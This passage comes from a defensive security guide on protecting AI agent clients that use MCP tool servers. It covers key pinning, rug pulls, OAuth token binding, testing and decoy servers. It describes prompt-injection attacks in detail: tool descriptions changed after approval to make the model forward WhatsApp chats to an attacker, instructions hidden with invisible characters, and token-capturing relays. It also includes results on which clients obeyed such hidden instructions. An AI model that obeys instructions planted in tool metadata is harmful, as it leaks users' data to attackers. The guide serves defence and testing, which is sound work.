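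Ana's client can get its pins in advance from an administrator or from the ticket company's documentation. Otherwise, it can accept the values it receives at the first connection and require the same ones afterwards, which is called trust on first use. SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote computers, commonly works this way. It shows the user a hash of the remote computer's key the first time, stores the key if the user agrees, and warns if a different key appears later.

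Pinning a key at the first connection doesn't protect the user if a false server is already there. If Ana installs "tickets" from a misleading guide, her client pins the relay's key and finds a match every day after that. When she later corrects the URL, the client warns her about the genuine server, and she may conclude that her correction was a mistake.

New laptops and reinstalled clients also start without pins. A temporary build machine starts without them on every run, so trust on first use never protects it. The company has to supply the pins for such machines with the rest of the configuration.

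If the first tool definitions are malicious, pinning preserves them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, recommends that clients show users the initial descriptions and alert them to any change. However, attackers can use zero-width characters to hide instructions in the displayed text, as kayssel points out. The client should mark or reject these characters.

### The rug pull

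In a rug pull, a server changes its tools after the user has accepted them. Invariant Labs described this danger for MCP on 1 April 2025 and demonstrated it six days later in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

The researchers connected an agent in Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, which had a tool that returned a random fact of the day. At the first start, when a user would approve the tool, its description was harmless. At the second start, the server sent a new description with instructions for the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to an attacker's number and include the user's chat history. According to the researchers, some clients showed users the first description, but none notified them when it changed.

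The attack didn't require the model to call the fact tool, so a client that checked hashes only before running a tool would have missed it. Cursor asked the user to approve the WhatsApp message, but the stolen text was outside the visible part of the dialog. Pinning the tool definitions would have caught the change at the second start, but a package digest would have matched both times because the same program contained both descriptions.

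Such a server can also limit the change to certain hours or users. A company's reviewer may then see only the harmless version, so each client has to check the definitions it receives. The demonstration dates from April 2025 and includes no success rate, so it is poor evidence of how current clients behave.

PolicyLayer, a vendor of agent security software, found no publicly named victim of an MCP rug pull in production as of April 2026. It excludes the fake Postmark server because it says the package was already compromised when first installed. But *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses that server as its main example of a rug pull.

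Errico and colleagues are right about users who had installed one of the 15 harmless versions, since the server later became malicious. But PolicyLayer's distinction matters when choosing what to pin. Checking a package digest would have detected the malicious release, while a hash of the tool definitions would probably still have matched.

An honest server can cause a similar problem. Errico and colleagues report that almost all hosts enable new tools as soon as a server offers them. If an update to a code-hosting server adds a tool that deletes repositories, the agent can use it without anyone's approval. The researchers recommend blocking the new tool and telling the user that it needs review, because nobody has a reason to review a tool that fails silently.

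### Invariant's scanner today

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for these attacks four days after the WhatsApp demonstration. The scanner hashes tools to detect changes, which Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* calls tool pinning. A changed description produces warning W003, "Entity has changed", according to Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*. This warning ranks below a detected prompt injection, for which the reference tells users to deactivate the tool immediately.

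The security company Snyk now maintains the scanner as Agent Scan. The open-source data service ecosyste.ms lists version 0.6.0 from August 2026 and frequent code changes. The feature list that Snyk published with an early version of Agent Scan still includes detecting rug pulls by hash.

A scan finds a change only when someone runs it, and by then the model may have read the new description. Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Valuta* also warns that Agent Scan reads a local server's definitions by running the command in the server's configuration entry. If the entry led to one of the false cryptocurrency servers, the scan would start the malware. According to Snyk's documentation, the scanner stores its state in `~/.mcp-scan` by default, and a process running as the same user can edit files there. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, which some companies may not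 allow.

mcpseal, a small open-source program, blocks changed definitions before the client receives them. It stores a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema in a lock file, which the team keeps in its repository. It then rewrites the client configuration so that each server starts through mcpseal's own proxy. Someone who edits the lock file has to get the change past code review. But an attacker who can edit the client configuration on Ana's computer can remove the proxy, so the entry needs its own protection.

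### Drift checks in Microsoft's gateway specification

Companies can also check for changes to tool definitions at a gateway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (July 2025), a draft specification, describes two such checks. A security scanner stores separate hashes of each tool's description and input schema, and reports a change to either as a critical rug pull. A drift detector stores a baseline snapshot of all the tools on a server and grades later changes by type.

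The two checks can grade the same change very differently:

| Change on the ticket server | Security scanner | Drift detector |
|---|---|---|
| New description for `reply_to_ticket` | Critical | Information only |
| New optional parameter | Critical | Warning |
| New required parameter | Critical | Critical |
| New tool | No stored hash to compare | Warning |
| Missing tool | Not part of this comparison | Critical |

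The drift detector grades changes mostly by whether existing calls will still work, so it ranks a missing tool above a new description, which usually doesn't break them. This order is wrong for security, because the attack in Invariant Labs' demonstration needed only a new description. An operator who looks only at the detector's critical alerts would miss that attack, so the scanner's result should decide whether the model gets the new text.

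The drift detector also relies on trust on first use. If it has no baseline for a server, it stores the current tools as the baseline and reports no drift. Microsoft's specification prescribes the same response when a comparison fails, even though it requires every component to "fail closed", or refuse when something goes wrong. An attacker who can make the comparison fail, perhaps with a malformed schema, could therefore replace the baseline with their own definitions. A developer who uses the specification should instead keep the old baseline and block the new tools.

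The rule for the security scanner is similarly unclear. It requires the scanner to update the "stored fingerprint version" after finding a change, but doesn't specify whether the new hashes replace the old ones. If they do, the next check succeeds and the operator gets only one alert. It is safer to replace the old hashes only after someone has approved the change.

Microsoft's client must also refuse connections to localhost addresses. This would have stopped Mitiga's relay, but it also blocks legitimate local HTTP servers, and an attacker can avoid it by moving the relay to an outside domain.

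### How pins failed on the web

Browsers tried public-key pinning on a large scale and abandoned it. RFC 7469, a 2015 standard, let a website send a `Public-Key-Pins` header with hashes of its keys and how long browsers should remember them. During that time, a browser refused to connect if the site's certificates contained none of those keys. Few sites adopted the header. In 2017, Chrome's developers announced plans to remove support for it, and Firefox later dropped it too.

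The main danger was that a site could lock out its own visitors. *Smashing Magazine*, a publication for web designers, did this in 2016 when it replaced an expiring certificate and the new key didn't match the pins in returning visitors' browsers. The standard required a backup pin for this situation, but a backup helps only if the site still has the backup's private key and can use it.

An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also use the header against it by sending visitors a pin for his own key. After the owner recovered the site, those visitors' browsers would block it until the pin expired, and the attacker could demand money for the key.

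Ana's client has the same lockout risk and the same weakness at the first connection. A hostile pin is a danger only if her client accepts new pins from the server. The client should instead take pins from the protected trust store, where an attacker who controls the ticket server can't add any.

A company can also fix an incorrect pin more easily than a website could. Ana's administrator can send a corrected pin to every laptop, while a website had no good way to reach visitors whose browsers refused to connect. The ticket company is closer to the website's position, since it may have thousands of customers and not know which have pinned its key.

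Browsers commonly ignored these pins when a certificate came from an authority that someone had installed on the computer, which let companies keep inspecting encrypted traffic through a proxy. If Ana's client made the same exception, her key pin would no longer protect her from an attacker who controls such a proxy. A company that needs to inspect traffic can pin the proxy's key instead.

### Replacing a pin

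The ticket company can change its server key without causing a lockout or a prompt if it prepares the change:

1. It creates a backup key pair and stores the private key away from the server. It publishes the hashes of both public keys, and Ana's trust store records both.
2. It announces the date of the change on its documentation site several weeks ahead.
3. On that date, the server starts using the backup key. Ana's client already has the hash and accepts the connection.
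4. The company publishes the hash of a new backup key. Ana's administrator confirms it on the company's site, adds it to the trust store and removes the old key's hash.

If someone steals the old key, the company switches to the backup key immediately, and the administrator removes the old key's hash without waiting for an announced date.

A new package release or tool definition can't have a pin in advance, so someone has to review what has changed. The client needs the full text of the approved definitions for this, because two different hashes don't show which words changed. It might display this:

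```diff
- "description": "Send a reply to the customer."
+ "description": "Send a reply to the customer. Accepts Markdown."
```

The client withholds `reply_to_ticket` from the model until someone approves the new text. It can keep offering `get_ticket`, whose definition hasn't changed. After approval, the client stores the new hash and keeps the old record in case the reviewer made a mistake.

For packages, Errico and colleagues propose a private registry that offers only approved versions, with a full security review of every update. This prevents a malicious release from reaching users unnoticed, but it delays security fixes. A company therefore needs a faster review for urgent fixes, or it will stay pinned to a version with a known weakness.

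If the ticket company loses both server keys, Ana's client will refuse the genuine server. Her administrator then needs another way to confirm the new key, such as calling the company on a number from the contract and comparing the hash with the one on its documentation site. As with a failed signature, the error message shouldn't include a button to accept the new key. If she has no administrator, she can delete the pin and reconnect, with all the risks of a first connection.

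### How many prompts?

Suppose Ana uses 20 servers and each changes its definitions twice a month. Her client shows her 40 prompts a month, or about two every working day. If one of the year's 480 prompts is for a malicious change, she has to notice it among 479 harmless ones. OpenAI's objection that people stop reading repeated approvals is more convincing here than for server entries, which rarely change.

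A central reviewer reduces the work considerably. If 50 developers use the same 20 servers and each developer approves every change, they see 2,000 prompts a month in total. One person reviewing the changes for everybody would see only 40 and could spend more time on each.

A publisher's signature can reduce the number of prompts further. Suppose 15 of the 20 publishers sign their tool manifests, and the client accepts a correctly signed change without prompting the user. The other five servers cause 10 prompts a month, and 30 signed changes take effect without review.

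A dishonest publisher, or a thief with the signing key, can then change a description without triggering a prompt, so Ana loses the protection the pin gave her.

The client could still prompt Ana when a signed change adds a tool or a parameter. If a fifth of the 30 signed changes do this, she gets 6 more prompts, for a total of 16. But the 24 changes she doesn't see include edits to descriptions, which were all Invariant Labs needed for its attack.

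A company is therefore safer if it skips the prompt only for publishers it already trusts with the data, and has the central reviewer read their changes too. Even then, a publisher has more power than it had before. The ticket company already holds Ana's tickets, but it could change the description of `reply_to_ticket` to tell the model to include text from her private notes.

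## Limiting what a false server can do with a token

A relay in front of "tickets" receives Ana's access token with every call. The ticket server checks that the token is valid and that it permits the requested action, but can't tell who sent it. This is why Mitiga's researchers could use a captured token in a separate Claude session.

A captured token may also work at a different service. Suppose Ana's company uses one sign-in service for both "tickets" and "helpdesk-search", and its tokens don't name the server they are for. A dishonest "helpdesk-search" can then use Ana's token at the ticket server. *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (Jones, Hunt and Parecki) points out that the dishonest server can also choose the token's permissions, by asking Ana's client for ones that only the ticket server needs.

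Several additions to OAuth make a captured token less useful. They apply at different steps of the sign-in, which normally goes like this:

1. The client calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its metadata, a short document about itself.
2. The client reads there which authorization server issues tokens for this tool server.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens.
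4. Ana signs in with her browser and approves the permissions. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and sends the token with its calls.

A false server supplies the answers in the first two steps, so it can influence everything that follows.

### Metadata that must match the address

The ticket server's metadata might contain:

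```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.tickets.example/",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.tickets.example"]
}
```

RFC 9728 (Jones et al.) requires the client to compare `resource` with the URL it contacted and discard the document if they differ. Suppose the relay listens at `http://localhost:8931/` and passes on the genuine document unchanged. The `resource` value won't match the relay's address, so the client must stop before Ana signs in. Only the client can enforce this, because the ticket company sees just a request for a public document.

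The relay can pass the comparison by putting its own address in `resource` and leaving the genuine authorization server in place. A strict client would still refuse because the standard requires an `https` address, but the attacker can move the relay to a domain he owns. The comparison prevents a server from claiming another server's address, but it doesn't show that Ana meant to use this server.

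Some developers want a looser rule. In *OAuth Resource URI Validation Too Strict*, a user of the C# kit asks for a way to ignore the path or turn off the comparison. Turning it off would let even the unmodified document through the relay.

*Update to OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata Resource Identifier Validation* (McGuinness and Parecki, 2026), a draft that was due to expire in August, proposes a safer change. It would let `resource` have a shorter path than the server's URL, but only with `https` and on the same host and port, so the localhost relay would still fail. The change is riskier where many customers share a host. An attacker at `https://host.example/evil` could claim `https://host.example/` and obtain a token that other customers' servers might accept. The current rule would reject the attacker's document. The draft advises servers on shared hosts to give their full path,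 but a dishonest customer can ignore that advice.

### A token for one named server

When the client requests a token, it gives the tool server's address in the `resource` parameter, which RFC 8707 defines. The authorization server can then issue a token for that tool server alone, which is called the token's audience.

The relay's rewritten metadata causes Ana's client to request a token for `http://localhost:8931/`. The ticket company's authorization server can stop the attack by refusing to issue a token for an unknown address. If it issues one anyway, the ticket server must reject it because the token is for a different server.

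This depends on the authorization server, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that some don't support the parameter. One that ignores it may put the ticket server's address in every token, so the ticket server's check succeeds too. A company with a dozen tool servers can list their addresses. That may be impractical for a service with thousands of changing addresses, and Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, consider audience restrictions "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments.

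The audience gives no protection if Ana's client already has a token for the genuine ticket server and sends it to the relay. Model Context Protocol forbids clients from sending a tool server any token that the tool server's authorization server didn't issue. But the relay can name the genuine authorization server as its own, so the old token seems to qualify. The client should therefore store each token under both the authorization server and the tool server's address, as McGuinness and Parecki describe. It then finds no token for the relay's localhost address and has to start a new sign-in.

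### Checking the issuer

The relay can also name an authorization server that the attacker runs, such as `https://login.tickets-help.example`. This server can't impersonate `https://login.tickets.example`, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject metadata if the issuer, the authorization server's identifier, differs from the one the client used to look up the metadata.

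The attacker can still combine the two services in a mix-up attack. His sign-in address forwards Ana's browser to the ticket company's real page, with the genuine server's address in the `resource` parameter. Ana signs in, and the code returns to her client. The client then sends the code to the attacker's server, and he exchanges it for her token. OAuth's one-time secret, called PKCE, ties a code to the client that requested it, but it doesn't prevent this attack because the client sends the secret along with the code.

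RFC 9207 addresses this by having the authorization server return its identifier, `iss`, with the code. Ana's client recorded the attacker's issuer before the sign-in but receives the ticket company's, so it must stop without sending the code.

The client enforces this check, but the genuine authorization server has to supply `iss`. If it doesn't, the client checks the metadata to see whether to expect `iss`. The attacker wrote that metadata, so the client continues. The Model Context Protocol only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`, because not all of them do yet. A future version will require clients to reject responses without it, according to the protocol's release candidate announcement.

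A more patient attacker can register his authorization server with the ticket company as an ordinary application. That server sends Ana to the company's real sign-in page for the application, keeps the resulting token, and gives her client a token of its own. All the values her client compares are then consistent. Jones and colleagues warn that neither the client nor the genuine authorization server may detect such a proxy, and they make the client responsible for finding the right authorization server. Ana might notice that the sign-in page names an unfamiliar application.

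It is safer to record `https://login.tickets.example` in her trust store as the only issuer for `tickets`, next to the expected host name. This also detects an intruder on the genuine ticket server who changes only its metadata.

Some clients have credentials, such as an ID and a password from the ticket company. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires clients to store these under their issuer and never use them with a different issuer. If the issuer changes, the client must register again. If someone set up the credentials in advance, the client should instead show an error, which could alert Ana to the relay. But the method recommended for clients and servers with no prior relationship uses a web address as the client's ID. This ID works with every issuer, so a change of issuer causes no error.

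### Tokens tied to a client key

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which Fett and colleagues define in RFC 9449, makes a token useless without a private key. The client creates a key pair and proves that it has the private key when it requests a token. The authorization server ties the token to the public key. From then on, the client signs a new proof for every call. If Ana's client calls the relay, the signed data look like this:

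```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "http://localhost:8931/",
  "iat": 1796040000,
  "jti": "b41f...",
  "ath": "7Qm2..."
}
```

`htm` is the request method, `htu` the target address, `iat` the time, `jti` a unique identifier and `ath` a hash of the access token. When the relay forwards the call, the ticket server rejects it because `htu` doesn't match the server's own address, `https://mcp.tickets.example/`. If the relay corrects `htu`, the signature no longer matches. The relay can't sign a new proof with another key, because the token works only with Ana's key.

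The ticket server has to enforce this. It must refuse ordinary bearer tokens, or the relay can omit DPoP from its metadata and lead the client to request a bearer token. It should also read its own address from its settings rather than from a request header, which the relay can set to match the proof.

Mutual TLS can also tie a token to a key. Under RFC 8705, the authorization server associates the token with the client's certificate, and the ticket server accepts the token only over a connection that uses this certificate. The relay can't open such a connection without Ana's private key.

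DPoP and mutual TLS differ when the attacker intercepts calls to the correct address, for example through a company's inspection proxy. With DPoP, Ana's client signs a proof for `https://mcp.tickets.example/`, which the proxy can forward. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so the attacker can also change the text of a reply that her client sends. Mutual TLS prevents both, but it also stops honest inspection proxies from working.

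| Attack | Token for one server | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "helpdesk-search" uses its token at "tickets" | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Localhost relay forwards a token issued for "tickets" | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Inspection proxy forwards a call to "tickets" | Works | Works | Fails |
| Thief copies the token but not the key | Works at "tickets" | Fails | Fails |
| Same-user process can use the key | Works | Works | Works |

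### When a same-user process can use the key

If Ana's client keeps its private key in an ordinary file, a process running under her account can copy the key and the token and use both from anywhere. Some operating systems and security chips can store a key so that no program can copy it, but the process may still be able to request signatures. If it can, the relay replaces the client's proof with one for the ticket server's address. Fett and colleagues discuss the same problem for malicious code inside a web application and conclude that DPoP most likely can't prevent it.

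A key that can't be copied still restricts the attacker to Ana's machine. He could prepare proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere, but the ticket server can prevent this by requiring a fresh random value in each proof. The attacker loses access once Ana removes the malicious process, whereas a stolen bearer token would keep working until it expired or she revoked it.

The process can also start its own sign-in under the client's name and receive the code at a localhost address, as many genuine clients do. DPoP doesn't help here because the attacker supplies the key from the start. The Model Context Protocol recommends that authorization servers show an additional warning when an application receives codes only at localhost.

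### What the July specification requires

For remote servers that use authorization, the 2026-07-28 version of MCP sets these rules:

| Protection | Client | Tool server or authorization server |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata match | Must use RFC 9728, which requires the match | Tool server must publish metadata |
| Token for one server | Must name the server in its requests | Tool server must reject tokens for other servers |
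| Issuer | Must check `iss` if it is present | Authorization server should send `iss` |
| Client credentials | Must not use them with another issuer | No matching rule |
| DPoP and mutual TLS | Not in the list of standards | Not in the list of standards |
| Access token lifetime | No rule | Authorization server should keep it short |
| Permissions | Should request only those it needs | Tool server should name those it needs |

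*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the new rules as clarifications of established OAuth practice. This is fair, and a bearer token is as useful to a thief under the new version as it was before.

Some of the rules also took time to reach the software. In June 2026, *feat(client,core): RFC 9207 iss parameter validation on authorization responses (SEP-2468)* (mattzcarey, 2026) proposed code for the `iss` check in the official TypeScript kit. The code was still a draft seven weeks before the release, so Ana should find out whether her client's version includes the check.

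The specification allows optional authorization extensions, and DPoP would fit naturally as one, but the DPoP work described here is not an official extension. In February, nypdmax (2026) proposed code for the official Python kit in *feat(auth): add unified auth protocol discovery and optional DPoP support*, which the maintainers had yet to accept. Frontegg publishes an add-on for the JavaScript kit. A client with DPoP still needs an authorization server that issues key-bound tokens and a tool server that checks the proofs. The metadata format in RFC 9728 already has fields where a server can declare support for DPoP or mutual TLS.

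### Letting the identity provider decide

Normally, Ana signs in and approves each server's request for a token. SEP-990, a Model Context Protocol proposal listed as final, lets her company's identity provider decide which servers get one instead. Administrators can see and control which tool servers employees use, and employees no longer have to authorize each one.

Model Context Protocol describes this as an opt-in extension for clients. Ana signs in to her client through the identity provider. When the client needs to use "tickets", it asks the identity provider for a signed statement addressed to the ticket company's authorization server. The identity provider issues the statement only if its policy allows the access, and the client then exchanges the statement for an access token.

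The localhost relay should fail the policy check because no administrator has approved its address, and a false authorization server should fail it too. The identity provider has to check both the tool server and the authorization server, since a relay can combine its own address with the genuine issuer. The ticket company also has to support this method and should turn off its ordinary sign-in for Ana's company. Otherwise, the relay's metadata can lead her client back to the ordinary sign-in.

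### Lifetimes, permissions and separate approval

While a relay is in place, it receives every new token, however short the token's lifetime. A short lifetime limits how long captured tokens work after the relay is removed. If tokens last an hour and Ana removes the relay at three o'clock, the last one it captured stops working by four.

The client sends its refresh token only to the authorization server, so a relay doesn't normally receive it. Mitiga found that Claude Code stored the refresh token together with the access token, so a process running as the same user might be able to read it. For clients without credentials of their own, the Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief uses a copy, either he or Ana's client will eventually present a token that has already been replaced. The authorization server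 can treat this as a sign of theft and cancel access for both.

In OAuth, permissions are called scopes, and a scope might let Ana's agent read tickets but not reply to customers. A relay can try to get more scopes, because the Model Context Protocol has clients treat the scopes listed in a server's refusal as authoritative for the current operation. The relay can list permission to export all tickets in its first refusal, or refuse a later call and request it then. The client should then ask for the new scopes together with those it already had. The sign-in page may list them, but Ana could easily approve a request that looks routine. Her company can prevent this by limiting the scopes each server can get, either in the client or in the identity provider.

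Even a suitable scope doesn't determine whether a particular call should go ahead. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a ledger but must never transfer funds. Tigera sells software that checks calls against such policies, but the gap is real. A policy can limit a relay that uses Ana's token, though it can't detect an altered reply that stays within the rules.

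For sensitive actions, the ticket company can ask Ana to confirm what it has received. If a relay has changed the bank account number in her reply, she can see the wrong number before the company sends the message. The request has to reach her outside the relay, for instance on the company's website or in its phone app. MCP lets a server ask the user a question during a call, but the question and answer would pass through the relay, which could hide the question from Ana and answer yes for her.

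### Calls that need no valid token

An imitation server can avoid these checks by never asking for a token, since a client normally starts a sign-in only after a server refuses a call. Requiring a sign-in wouldn't help, because the imitation server can accept any token. Either way, it gets the arguments of every call and can invent the results. A relay that DPoP keeps out of the ticket server can do the same, because it reads the arguments before the ticket server refuses the forwarded call.

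## Testing an installation, detecting a false server and recovering

Ana's company can find out which protections its client really has by changing one thing at a time on a machine that holds nothing of value.

### Seven harmless changes

A disposable virtual machine is enough for testing. It runs the same client version and settings as Ana's laptop, but has no real accounts or tokens. It connects to the company's own small test servers, which log every request. The tester approves the servers, gives the client a fake access token and saves a snapshot of the machine. She then makes one change, restarts the client, asks for a test ticket, reads the servers' logs and restores the snapshot.

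| Change | Expected result | What a silent success reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The URL of `tickets` leads to another test server | A refusal, or a prompt with both URLs, before that server receives the token | Anyone who can edit the file can collect calls and perhaps tokens |
| The command of `notes` starts a program that creates an empty file | A prompt before the file exists | An old approval lets new code run |
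| A private test registry serves an altered package under the same version number | The installer reports a wrong digest and stops | Whoever controls the registry or a mirror chooses the code |
| The description of `get_ticket` gains a harmless sentence | The client withholds the tool until someone approves the new text | A server can put new text before the model at any time |
| The signed manifest expired yesterday | The client offers none of the server's tools | An attacker can keep using old definitions |
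| The manifest has no signature | The client offers none of the server's tools | An attacker can avoid the check by leaving the signature out |
| The server has a valid certificate for the right name, but a different key | The client closes the connection before it sends the token | Anyone with an acceptable certificate, such as an inspection proxy, can read the calls |

To test an expired manifest, the tester signs a new one with an expiry date of yesterday. Changing the machine's clock instead could also make the certificate checks fail, and she wouldn't know which check had failed.

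If a test server is broken, a tester can mistake the failed connection for the client refusing an altered server. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code lists a server as "Failed to connect" when it doesn't respond and as "Pending approval" when it comes from a project file and the user hasn't approved it. Only "Pending approval" shows that the client is waiting for a decision. To avoid this mistake, the tester should check from a fresh installation that each altered server works.

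The client passes the test only if it prompts the user again after the change, not just at the first start. VS Code prompts the user to confirm trust in a newly installed server before starting it, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code*.

An ordinary client will probably fail the tests of signatures and server keys, because MCP doesn't require those protections. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't require a new approval when a definition changes either, so the client may also fail the description test. If a simulated attack succeeds without a warning, the client doesn't have a bug, but Ana's company has to add the missing check elsewhere, for instance at a gateway.

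The tester should repeat the description test, changing only the input schema. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) ran Invariant's scanner, mcp-scan 0.4.2, against a tool that had gained a parameter but kept the same description. The scanner gave no warning because it hashed only the description. Its developers removed that check in version 0.4.6, so a company that still relies on the scanner for pinning may have none.

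### What seven clients did with malicious tool descriptions

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven clients in November 2025. They connected each client to a malicious server, made an ordinary request such as adding two numbers, and observed whether the client followed instructions hidden in the tool's description. They tested four attacks: reading secret files, logging the user's other tool calls, creating a misleading link, and downloading and running a script.

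| Client and version | Model | Files | Logging | Link | Script | Checks tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | No |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Partly |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | No |
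| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partly |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | No |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | No |

The last column comes closest to measuring a client-side check. Five of the seven clients accepted the malicious descriptions without scanning them, and the other two caught only some obvious patterns. Yet 16 of the 28 attacks failed completely, often because the model refused what the client had let through. For example, Huang and colleagues attribute the blocked file reads in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

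Cursor failed all four tests, but it ran on several models, so part of the difference between clients may come from the models. The script test is weaker evidence than the others because Cursor and Cline ran the script when someone explicitly told them to, which doesn't show that the hidden description alone would have made them run it.

A client's ranking depends heavily on the method, as Cline's results show. Huang and colleagues recommend Cline and Claude Desktop for sensitive work. But in a companion paper on the same seven clients, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) rate Cline's risk as high, the worst fixed rating of the seven, because of reported data theft and code execution.

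The results that depended on a model's refusal are the most likely to have changed since, in either direction, because users now run newer models. The clients have changed too, with Cursor at version 3.22 and Claude Code at 2.1.285 by the end of September 2026. Huang and colleagues gave Cline the best rating for showing a tool's parameters to the user. But *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined Cline's source code and found that it now calls MCP tools by default without asking for approval. The same was true of 32 of the 41 open-source applications and development kits examined, while Gemini CLI and VS Code do ask.

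Huang and colleagues did not test changes to a URL, a package or a server key, or changes to a description after the user had approved it. Ameur and colleagues tested something closer to the last case. Their test server offered a file-reading tool, then partway through a session removed a restriction on it and added a parameter for an outside web address. The official TypeScript and Python kits sent calls that only the new definition allowed. Vercel's kit did the same unless the developer had switched on its drift detection.

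They didn't run any complete application this way. They read VS Code's source code, in which an approval survives such a change, and Claude Code's documentation, which suggests the same. They couldn't determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do, so Ana's company has to run the test itself if it uses either.

### A baseline and useful alerts

To notice a false server in daily use, the company first needs a baseline, which is a record of what should be on each laptop. It contains the approved server entries with their variables filled in, the hooks, the trusted folders and the full text of the tool definitions. The company keeps it on another machine, where programs running as Ana cannot reach it.

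According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores server entries in three scopes across two files, and running `claude mcp get` with a server's name shows which scope defines it. If the variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` is set, Claude Code reads `.claude.json` from that folder instead of the home directory. A program that watches only the usual path would then miss any edits to that file, so it should watch the variable too.

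Mitiga recommends alerts for unexpected URLs, new local proxies and edits to the configuration files. Claude Code itself writes to `~/.claude.json`, so an alert for every edit to that file would be useless. At every write, the monitoring program should compare the server entries, hooks and trusted folders with the baseline. A nightly check would miss an attacker who puts the genuine URL back when Ana stops work.

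New localhost addresses need the same kind of judgement. A new entry with a localhost address often just means a developer is trying out a local server. But if the existing entry for a remote service like "tickets" changes to a localhost address, somebody should look at it the same day.

A changed remote address isn't proof of an attack. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP Registry and found that 370 of them, about 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name. The address changes in the same way whether a provider switches hosting companies or an attacker takes over the listing, so whoever receives the alert should confirm the new host on the ticket company's own site. The Registry can't show whether a server's tools have changed, because none of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition.

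Ana's company may also be able to detect an imitation server by its answers. It can create a test ticket containing text that nobody else knows and have her client fetch it every morning. An attacker without access to the real tickets can't return the text, but one who relays requests to the real server can. The test needs an answer that stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated calls to tools on 16 servers. Seven tools behaved differently after 22 days or more, even though every server still reported the same version. One of the seven returned current conditions, which are supposed to change.

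### A normal log at the ticket company

Suppose a relay on Ana's laptop listens at `localhost:8931`, and she suspects nothing. The ticket company's log for one morning contains three calls. All of them come from Ana's account, with a valid token and from her office's network address. An investigator with only this log would have no reason to continue. Next to the client's own record, it looks different:

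| Time | Ticket company's log | Client's record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | `get_ticket`, 4182 | `get_ticket`, 4182, sent to `localhost:8931` |
| 10:06 | `get_ticket`, 3977 | No call |
| 10:11 | `reply_to_ticket`, 4182, text hash `77c1...` | `reply_to_ticket`, 4182, text hash `e90b...`, sent to `localhost:8931` |

At 10:02 the relay only read the ticket, and both sides recorded the same call, so the only clue is the address in the client's record. At 10:06 somebody used Ana's token for a ticket her client never requested. It may have been Ana on a second device, so the investigator has to ask her. The call at 10:11 is more serious because the ticket company received a different reply from the one the client sent.

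An attacker who only reads therefore stays hidden unless the client records the address it actually connected to as well as the name `tickets`. With an imitation server, the client's record contains calls that the ticket company never received.

Few clients keep such a record. Huang and colleagues found complete logs of tool calls only in Cline. Claude Desktop and Continue had partial logs, Cursor and Langflow had none, and the researchers couldn't determine what Claude Code and Gemini CLI kept. A company gateway can't supply the record in this case, because the relay sits between Ana's client and the gateway, and the gateway would log the altered reply. The record also has to leave the laptop as soon as the client writes it, or the process that runs the relay can edit it too.

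### Zeltser's decoy server

A decoy can reveal an attacker who explores the configuration before changing anything. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* adds an entry with a tempting name, "vault", alongside the real server entries. Its URL leads to a small web program that imitates a tool server and offers two fake tools, one for reading secrets and one for querying a production database. The first returns made-up cloud credentials and the second refuses access. The program sends an alert for each of these steps.

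A request for the tool list shows that someone is looking around. A tool call reveals more about the intruder's aim, because its arguments may contain the name of the secret or database table the intruder wants. If the false credentials are set up to report their use, trying them triggers a second alert.

Ana's own agent would also connect to "vault" at every start and cause false alarms. Zeltser prevents this in Claude Code by adding the name to `disabledMcpjsonServers`, a setting for entries in `.mcp.json`. For other entries, Claude Code has a separate list of servers disabled in a project. A scanner that connects to every configured server would still set off the alarm. The security company Thinkst (2026) offers a ready-made decoy of the same kind and likewise advises MCP users to leave the entry disabled and set the alert for tool calls.

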